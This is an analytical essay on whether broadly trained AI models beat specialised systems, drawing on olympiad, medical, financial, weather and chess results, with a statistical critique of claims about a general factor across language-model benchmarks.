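The best-known explanation comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In each of his examples, researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a cruder method that can use far more computing power overtakes it, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

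In the 1970s, the US defence agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods, which relied on much less of this knowledge and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks that had only a few built-in assumptions.

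Sutton names search and learning as the only two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computing they get. He counts Deep Blue among the successes because of its massive search, even though it also used 8,000 mostly hand-made patterns. So "general" in his essay describes a method. Deep Blue could play only chess, but the deep search it relied on works in many games.

The lesson doesn't explain why one model trained on everything should beat a model trained on a single field, since both of them learn. The usual explanation is that different fields share structure. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its weights after each error. In effect, it tries to make the following quantity small:

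$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d} w_d \, L_d(\theta)$$

Here $L_d$ is the model's average error on text from domain $d$, $w_d$ is that domain's share of the training data, and $\theta$ is the set of weights shared by all domains. The model has too few weights to store a separate method for every document. A legal argument, a proof and a bug report all require it to keep track of what follows from what. If it learns to do this once, many terms of the sum shrink.

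Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skill takes a million examples to learn and is useful in 100 fields, each with only 50,000 examples. A specialist model trained on one field has too few examples to learn the skill, but a general model trained on all 100 has five million, which is enough. If one field has 100 million examples of its own, however, its specialist can learn the skill from those alone, while a generalist has to share its weights with 99 other subjects. If the explanation is right, generalists should do better where a field has little data and a lot in common with other fields, and specialists should stay ahead where a field has plenty of data that is unlike data from other fields.

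### The mathematics olympiad

The best-documented comparison comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two 4.5-hour sessions.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model combined with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trained on each proof it found so that it could solve harder problems. To give it enough practice, the team used a version of Gemini, Google's broadly trained model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. AlphaProof also kept training during the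 contest on variations it generated of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deduction, and solved its problem within 19 seconds.

Together they solved four problems, none of them in combinatorics, and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the questions into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who graded the proofs, wrote on X that human contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time, according to Scientific American.

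A year later Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini called Deep Think, which read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. It solved five of the six problems, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI matched that score with an experimental language model. The company said the model was not IMO-specific, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the most impressive part of the result.

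In 2026 two Chinese companies reported perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. The social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese) achieved its score with dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a family of three language models, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei announced the same result for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

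| Year | System | Conditions | Score out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Questions in formal language, up to three days | 28 | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Official questions, exam time, extra mathematics training, sample solutions and hints | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Official questions, exam time, no tools or internet | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
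| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 and Celia | Questions after the human exam, a time limit, no human help | 42 each | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |

The table suggests that the generalists overtook the specialists in a single year, but other things changed that year too. Deep Think was broadly trained but had a good deal of specialised help. Google DeepMind trained it further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and advice on how to approach olympiad problems. When *MathArena* (2025) set the same questions to models already on the market, none reached 40%. The IMO confirmed that Deep Think's proofs were correct but did not examine how Google DeepMind had produced them.

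Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* interprets the gap differently, arguing that Deep Think merely realised a potential that general models already had. The best public model had solved one fairly difficult problem and come close on two easier ones when given four attempts. Later results favour this view. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports a software vendor's test on the 2026 problems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for about three dollars and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for about 17 dollars. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for about 12 cents, two points more than the specialised systems of 2024, although on different problems.

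Unofficial scores like these are rough. Four systems scored a perfect 42 in a test run by the investor Deedy Das, but one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored only 35 in Cline's test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude, not the IMO, graded Das's test. Another of his four perfect scores went to a specialised system from the start-up Axiom Math, so the olympiad can no longer show which approach is better at the top of the scale.

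### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of much harder problems, some of them at the level of mathematical research. Its scores are difficult to use for comparing generalists with specialists, because outsiders often cannot tell how much specialised help a model had. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* says that OpenAI got its FrontierMath results while it had exclusive access to FrontierMath data, which the benchmark's creators did not disclose. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it could have used them to choose similar training material. The essay adds that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better later without such access, but cautions against taking any closed model's reported score at face value. Specialised help would matter more for a claim that a model became good at mathematics by learning about everything than for a claim about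 how useful it is.

### Medicine and finance

A 2023 comparison did much to convince people that specialised language models were a poor investment. Google had made Med-PaLM 2 by training a broad model further on medical material, and it correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, which imitate the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then reported getting 90.2% from GPT-4 by changing only the prompts, without further training. For each question, they showed GPT-4 similar solved questions, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written itself. They also asked each question several times with the answer options in a different order, and took the most common answer.

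The error rate fell by about a quarter, from 13.5% to 9.8%. But the solved examples were medical, so GPT-4 had some specialised help. Google regained the lead in 2024 with Med-Gemini, a newer broad model with further medical training and web search, which scored 91.1%. Later that year Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length, did better without special prompts than GPT-4 had with their elaborate ones. Each new broad model made the previous round of medical specialisation look unnecessary, but researchers then specialised the new model too. These results all come from exam questions, which are much easier to score than the treatment of patients.

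In finance, Bloomberg trained its 50-billion-weight model BloombergGPT from scratch on about half financial documents and half general text. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements.

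OpenAI never disclosed the size of GPT-4, but it was almost certainly a much larger model with much more computing behind it, so this was not a fair test of breadth against depth. The result does show that a firm's excellent private collection of financial text did not make up for that disadvantage, as we would expect from Sutton's lesson. It is weaker evidence for shared structure between fields, because a GPT-4-sized model trained mostly on finance might have done better still.

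### Where specialists still lead

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, in regular service. The centre reported that AIFS beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%. Protein researchers still rely on specialised networks too. In the 2024 round of a blind test that AlphaFold 2 had won in an earlier round, the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2 and its successor, AlphaFold 3.

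In August 2025, language models were much weaker at chess than specialised engines. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for language models on Google's Kaggle platform, taking the final 4–0, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at around 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, is rated above 3,500. Newer language models may well play much better than o3 did, but they would need to gain more than 2,000 points to match Stockfish.

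The explanation from shared structure fits these fields rather well. A weather network takes in grids of temperature, pressure and wind, and AlphaFold produces the coordinates of atoms. Web pages about other subjects contain little that would help with either. Each field also has an exact score to train against and a large store of its own data in a uniform format or, in chess, a way to generate as much as needed. Speed matters too, since a chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a sentence.

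But a broad enough specialist can gain from variety within its own field. *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), by Cristian Bodnar and colleagues, describes Aurora, a Microsoft model trained first on many kinds of weather and climate data and then for particular jobs, such as forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths. They found that more varied data in the first stage improved the forecasts. This is better evidence of shared structure than the medical or financial comparisons, because the researchers could vary the training data and compare the results.

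AIFS, AlphaFold and Aurora are neural networks that learned from data, and Stockfish now uses a small one to judge positions. So specialised systems lead in these fields partly by following Sutton's advice. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception because its designers built geometry into the network.

### Generalists that use specialists

It is often hard to say whether a generalist or a specialist system achieved a result. Axiom Math's AxiomProver, for example, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) adds that five leading journals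 had accepted papers based on its proofs, with explanations written by human mathematicians.

We can judge how much a tool contributed to a result by imagining someone else using it. A language model that runs Stockfish will play superhuman chess, but so will a child who runs it, so the chess skill is Stockfish's. Lean, a proof checker, can detect an invalid step but does not propose the next one, so a child with Lean would prove nothing. Most of the credit for finding a proof therefore belongs to the system that proposed the steps, while the checker deserves credit for making the result trustworthy.

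That second contribution may remain valuable however good the models get. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses a paper by Gans in which errors remain unpredictable even as models improve. A legal assistant who trusts a model that handles 95% of contracts well may miss a confident mistake in a routine clause. *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong* argues that researchers tend to abandon specialised techniques once scale catches up, when they could combine the two. It gives the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method that programmers rarely use in its pure form because adding a simpler method for short lists makes it faster. Google DeepMind seems to agree at least in part. Luong and Lockhart say that its formal systems are still improving, and they expect agents that combine fluent language with formal checking to become invaluable to mathematicians.

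When a broad model is trained further on one field, it makes more sense to ask how much specialised data it needed. If a broad model needs a thousand medical examples to become a good diagnostician and a fresh network would need a hundred million, the broad training supplied nearly everything, whereas it supplied almost nothing if both need about the same amount. Deep Think's gold medal is ambiguous by this standard because Luong and Lockhart do not say how much mathematical material it took.

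Armstrong doubted that engineers could join very different specialists into a good generalist. Language models have proved fairly effective at joining them, because they can read a tool's instructions and write commands for it. But somebody still has to build each tool, and the combined system is limited to what its tools cover and what the language model can do unaided.

### Are language models a case of the Bitter Lesson?

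*The human knowledge loophole* separates two readings of Sutton. On the soft reading, methods that depend on computation outperform methods that depend on human knowledge. On the hard reading, scale is all anyone needs. The essay accepts that language models seem to show the power of scale, but doubts that they support even the soft reading, because people wrote nearly all the text that the models learn from. A chess program can easily generate its own games with uniform quality, but text that a language model generates still derives indirectly from human text.

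Sutton has his own doubts about language models. In a podcast conversation that the essay quotes, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He wondered whether systems that learn from experience would eventually replace them. Language models contain a huge amount of what people have discovered, and in 2019 he had written that AI agents should be able to discover as people do, rather than simply contain those discoveries.

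Trask answers in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that starting without human knowledge would be enormously wasteful. Babies and animals may not learn by imitating text, but evolution had already supplied much of what they would otherwise have to learn, and a machine built without human knowledge would have to repeat that process. This seems right as engineering, but Trask also concedes the loophole essay's main point by attributing the success of language models to the knowledge they inherited.

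I think we can best reconcile these views by distinguishing knowledge that engineers program from knowledge that a system learns. Nobody at OpenAI wrote down the rules of English grammar or contract law for GPT-4. To that extent Sutton was right, and the losing side in speech recognition was wrong to program such knowledge by hand. But his examples from chess and Go suggest that computation can replace human knowledge altogether, and language models do not show that.

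### One intelligence or many functions?

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander recalls that respectable researchers in the 2000s and 2010s dismissed "intelligence" as a mystical substance. They expected progress to come from linguists working on language and neuroscientists designing robot vision. By his account, OpenAI instead trained a very large network on a very large amount of text and got a system that uses language almost perfectly. He also quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist.

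His explanation is that a brain is also a large neural network, in a mildly clever arrangement that lets it learn anything. A larger network, a better arrangement or more training data should improve performance on a very wide range of mental tasks. On this view, "intelligence" is a sensible name for what better networks have more of.

Critics of Alexander reply that human abilities correlate largely because humans are built alike. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, so tests measure differences in how well the same parts work. AI systems can lack some of these parts entirely. GPT-4 might have come near the top in a written exam about football, but it could not have taken a practical exam. It could pass a bar exam, but without a lasting memory it could not represent a client over several meetings. A Minecraft-playing agent built on GPT-4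 learned to mine diamonds but could not build a house because it couldn't see. The critics accept a single scale for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but they think it doesn't work for comparing GPT-3 with a self-driving car, and that a concept with several factors would be more useful.

Alexander's defenders made two good objections. The first is that each brain uses much the same kind of neuron throughout, and neuron quality differs between people. That would produce correlated abilities even if vision and language were separate functions, and it would explain why g is related to something as simple as reaction speed. For AI systems, the amount of computation might play the same role. The second objection is that missing parts were limiting models less, because developers had improved them mainly by scaling them up and would soon add vision to the same network.

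The second objection has held up well, although engineers were able to fix the critics' examples. Broadly trained models now routinely accept images, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists gains over its predecessor in coding, operating a computer, long office tasks, mathematics and science. But developers had to add those functions deliberately, and making a text-only network larger would not have enabled it to process images.

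Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, claim stronger evidence against a single ability. They tested six older models on bar exam questions and on classic puzzles about logic and probability, and found no significant correlation between the two within any model. Their p-values imply only about seven data points per model, far too few to rule out a substantial link. Across the six models, the paper's average scores for law and reasoning correlate at about 0.83. Six models are also too few for a firm conclusion, but the data fit Alexander's view somewhat better.

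Still, the Bitter Lesson can't settle this dispute. It predicts that learning will beat hand-programming, which has happened with systems as broad as GPT-4 and as narrow as AIFS. That is good evidence for general training methods, at least where a method has enough data or can generate its own. Whether a model has a general ability is a separate question, which depends on whether training in some fields improves its performance in others. Aurora provides some evidence of this within the earth sciences. GPT-4's medical result is weaker evidence than it seems, because its training text almost certainly included a great deal of medicine.

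## Do the abilities of AI models rise and fall together?

The first of the four predictions was that a system that beats others at one kind of task will tend to beat them at other kinds too. Spearman tested this in schoolchildren. Researchers can test it in AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then calculating how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate across models.

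The abilities of language models correlate very strongly, more so than those of people. A paper from April 2026 claims that this correlation has weakened since 2024, but its evidence is weak. It is also unclear what the correlation means, because a strong common factor can arise in several ways without a single ability to learn.

### What the first principal component measures

Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, so researchers usually summarize the correlations in one figure. They first convert each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that benchmark's average, so that easy and hard benchmarks are comparable. They then look for the weighted sum of the converted scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would make the sum vary more.

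The component's share of the total variance tells us how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, and $r$ isn't negative, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five benchmarks, a correlation of 0.9 gives a 92% share of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 60%. Even a correlation of zero gives 20%, because each of five unrelated tests contains a fifth of the variance. A share therefore means little unless we also know the number of benchmarks.

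### Stronger correlations than among people

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar to one another. The 12 tests covered law, medicine, history, mathematics, reading and common sense.

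The models' scores on every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with between 0.45 and 0.50 among people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, while for people it accounts for 40 to 50%. Models with more parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of 0.54, but most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

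Beneath the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only one group of tests, which combined subject knowledge with reading. They had expected four separate groups for reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics, as in human tests. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.73 on 12 tests implies that the first principal component explains about 75% of the variance. Their figure of 66% is lower because they let the extra group account for part of what the knowledge and reading tests had in common.

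These correlations are strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 scores came from a single benchmark, MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, so a model that handles the format well scores higher on all nine. The scores for American and European history correlated at 0.97, but this is weak evidence about intelligence because the two subjects are so similar. None of the tests was spatial, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor.

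They also point out that models don't get tired or lose concentration, so a long test measures a model with very little error, which raises the correlations. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. That is still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 that psychologists find between the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests, even though those parts are also rather alike. So models do seem to differ from one another more uniformly than people do.

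Other studies also find positive correlations but disagree about how many factors explain them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were themselves correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. It concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

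### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once all the leading models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and developers move on to harder ones. As a result, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any benchmarks in common. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method first set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

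The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. For example, two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

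A computer program estimates all three sets of numbers together, so a benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. In 2026 it adopted a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

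One weakness is the treatment of perfect scores. The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies the model is about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% implies only about 22. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

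GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The index can't show that models have a single general ability, because it assumes they do. Epoch AI acknowledges this and compares the capability number to a chess player's Elo rating. But when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. This match would be unlikely if the index had no connection to real ability.

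But a model's overall index value doesn't show how its abilities differ between fields. Epoch AI calculates separate values for some fields. Astra has 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own domain.

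### Krakauer's rise and fall

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces how the first principal component changed over time. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who uses a capital G for the models' general factor, gathered published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models of December 2025. Only 42% of the table has entries, because developers don't run new models on old tests, and some tests didn't exist when the older models were current. His main results therefore concern the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions).

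The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. The other four accounted for 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%. Krakauer condenses such lists into an effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent numbers one would need to describe the differences between models. If $p_k$ is the share of component $k$, it is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Five equal shares of 0.2 would give $1/(5 \times 0.04) = 5$, and a single share of 1 would give 1. For the five benchmarks,

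$$d = \frac{1}{0.90^2 + 0.066^2 + 0.019^2 + 0.009^2 + 0.006^2} = \frac{1}{0.815} \approx 1.23$$

so the models differ along little more than one dimension.

Krakauer noted that newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, which is enough to make any two benchmarks correlate and so could inflate this figure. To remove the effect, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. The slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year for MMLU to 34 for MATH. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. This is probably his most useful result for the general-learning concept, because it means a model scoring above the trend for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

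He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each.

| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| All, date trend removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 4 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
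| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The analyses with four benchmarks leave out GPQA Diamond. In Krakauer's account, G rose while all laboratories took the same approach, building larger networks and using more training data, and fell when they began to specialise in coding, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools such as code interpreters. He concludes that AI is becoming more like Minsky's "society of mind", in which many specialised processes work together, and is not heading towards a single general ability.

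### Did the factor really fall?

The drop to 64% comes from only four models, too few to learn much about the correlations between four benchmarks. In so small a sample, even unrelated scores would show sizeable correlations by chance, some positive and some negative. A rough calculation, assuming unrelated and normally distributed scores, gives the first component an average share of about 60%. We therefore can't tell from the 64% share whether the general factor had weakened a little, weakened a lot or vanished, though the average correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence that some of it remained.

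Krakauer finds a sign of a second dimension in this period because the second component's eigenvalue is greater than 1. An eigenvalue is a component's variance, counted in units of one test, and a common rule of thumb is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1. Krakauer reports 1.88, but the value can be at most 1.44, because the eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4 and the first component's 64% share is 2.56. Even 1.44 would be unsurprising, because four models can yield at most three components, which makes the average eigenvalue 1.33 whatever the models are like. In an appendix, Krakauer says that he cannot test the last period statistically and that its second factor is only a description. He found only one significant factor in every analysis he could test.

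The earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, is based on seven models from each period. Krakauer calls it "real architectural divergence", because the date trend can't have much effect among models released within a few months of each other. That is a good reply to one objection, but he tests only whether each period has a general factor, not whether the two factors differ in strength. On four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size is smaller than one standard error, the typical size of chance error in a sample result. Averaging over six pairs reduces this error only somewhat, because all six use the same few models.

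He also infers that the whole field has now reached the weaker level of coherence, because the figure for all 19 models is 77% once the date trend is removed, the same as for April to September 2024. But those 19 models include the seven from the period when the figure was 92%, so the match can't show when any decline happened.

When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance in the four benchmarks never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This cumulative measure would react slowly to any change, because the old models stay in it and still differ greatly from the new ones. He reports a significant turning point in early 2024 ($p = 0.004$), but cautions that successive values share nearly all their data and that the test does not separate time trends from changes in structure. He also writes that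 the effective dimensionality of the five benchmarks rose to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This conflicts with his other figures, because if the first component has 90% of the variance, the effective dimensionality cannot exceed $1/0.90^2$, or about 1.23.

Even a real fall in the correlations would not necessarily mean that test scores depended less on a shared general ability. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a part specific to that test. If general ability has a variance of 9 across models and the specific part has a variance of 1, two tests correlate at $9/(9+1) = 0.90$. If the weakest models then drop out and the spread of general ability halves, its variance falls to 2.25 and the correlation becomes $2.25/(2.25+1) \approx 0.69$. This fall is about as large as the one Krakauer observed, though each score still depends on general ability in the same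 way as before.

Something like this probably happened. The period to March 2024 includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which has the lowest general score of the 19 models. In the next period, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, and many models came close to the maximum score on the easier tests. When most models score between 90% and 95%, the differences between them are small and depend heavily on a few badly worded questions. Krakauer notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis, but he doesn't estimate how much of the fall saturation could explain.

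The 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* have a general factor about as strong as one would expect from Ilić and Gignac's results from two years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in G. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, and because a sample with very weak and very strong models will always produce high correlations. Still, showing that G had fallen would require a sample of that size for each period, with tests hard enough to separate the models.

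### Reasoning and execution

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and examined what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which he calls a reasoning cluster, still correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, his execution cluster, correlated at 0.53. Correlations between the two clusters were strongly negative, down to −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither cluster. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which improving one ability weakens another once the general factor is set aside.

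Subtracting the first component would by itself produce most of those negative values. That component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model with a positive remainder on some benchmarks must therefore have a negative one on others. If the five remainders vary by the same amount, their average correlation is about −0.25 even for models without any trade-offs, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

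The clusters could still be real, because subtraction doesn't determine which benchmarks end up together. But a difference in difficulty would produce the same pattern, and GSM8K and HumanEval are older and easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond. To see what happens if models have only one ability, we can apply Epoch AI's formula to two easy benchmarks with a difficulty of 130 and two hard ones with a difficulty of 145, all with a slope of 0.2.

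| Capability of the model | Score on each easy benchmark | Score on each hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 1% |
| 135 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% |

The easy scores rise by 61 points from the first model to the second, while the hard scores rise by 11. From the second model to the third, the easy scores rise by 25 points and the hard scores by 61. Every score in the table comes from a single number, but a principal component can only fit straight lines, so an analysis based on it would suggest that these curves form two clusters.

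The clusters were not very stable either. When Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 before April 2024 to 0.13 afterwards, while the negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77. He thinks the division between reasoning and execution is real and the finer details depend on which models were available. With seven models in each period, the data may not be enough to support that conclusion.

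Krakauer also argues from G's weights that its nature has changed. The direction of the first component shifts slightly as each new model enters the analysis, and it shifted most, by 6.4 degrees, when DeepSeek V3 entered. Krakauer calls this the "great rotation" and connects it with models that leave routine work to tools. But 6.4 degrees is a small angle, and one unusual model seems enough to explain it. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set shifts the component by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees across all models, including DeepSeek V3. Krakauer also describes these benchmarks as meant for models without tools, so it's hard to see how tools could have changed the scores.

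In his data, HumanEval scores also correlated at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, which hints that programming and advanced knowledge are almost unrelated. However, only recent models have MMLU-Pro scores, and most recent models do very well on HumanEval, so the low correlation could also result from the narrow range of HumanEval scores.

### What a common factor could be

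Abilities are strongly correlated across models, whether or not the correlations have weakened, but this alone doesn't establish that models have a general ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single thing in the mind that causes the pattern. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the pattern needs such a cause, and each of their explanations has a rough counterpart in AI.

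Spearman attributed the general factor in people to a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later attributed it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. For AI models, the most plausible single cause is the amount of computing power used in training, which allows larger networks and more data. The general factor's correlation of 0.54 with parameter count fits this. But squaring the correlation gives 0.29, so parameter count accounts for less than a third of the variance in the factor. Parameter count is a crude measure, because it ignores how long a model trained and on what data.

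People also name the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, as the common cause. This shared design may well explain why additional computing power improves performance in both law and arithmetic. It can't be the whole explanation, because a design that all the models share doesn't explain why some are better than others.

In Thomson's alternative, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small processes. If each test uses a random half of all the processes, any two tests share half of the processes each one uses, and their scores correlate at 0.5, close to the average for human test-takers. The AI counterpart is shared training data. A language model learns a vast number of facts and routines from its training text, such as what "per cent" means, how to carry a digit or how a contract defines its terms, and each benchmark draws on thousands of them.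 A model that has learned more of them will do better on every benchmark.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. In their theory, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow during childhood. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. As a simplified version, imagine that each of two abilities reaches a level of its own plus a fraction $m$ of the other ability's level. If their own levels are unrelated and vary equally, the two abilities end up with a correlation of

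$$r = \frac{2m}{1 + m^2}$$

With $m = 0.25$ this is 0.47, so fairly weak mutual help is enough to match the human figures. In AI, mutualism would mean that training on code improves mathematical reasoning and vice versa. Mutualism is a form of transfer, and it supports the general-learning concept more than the other explanations do, although it involves several abilities that strengthen one another.

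Kovacs and Conway's 2016 process overlap theory starts from the fact that very different tests all need attention and short-term memory. A person with poor attention will do badly at both vocabulary and geometry, and a gift for geometry won't make up for it. Language models have similar bottlenecks. Every benchmark requires a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long question and give its answer in the right format. Even a knowledgeable model will lose marks in every subject if it often puts its answer in the wrong place.

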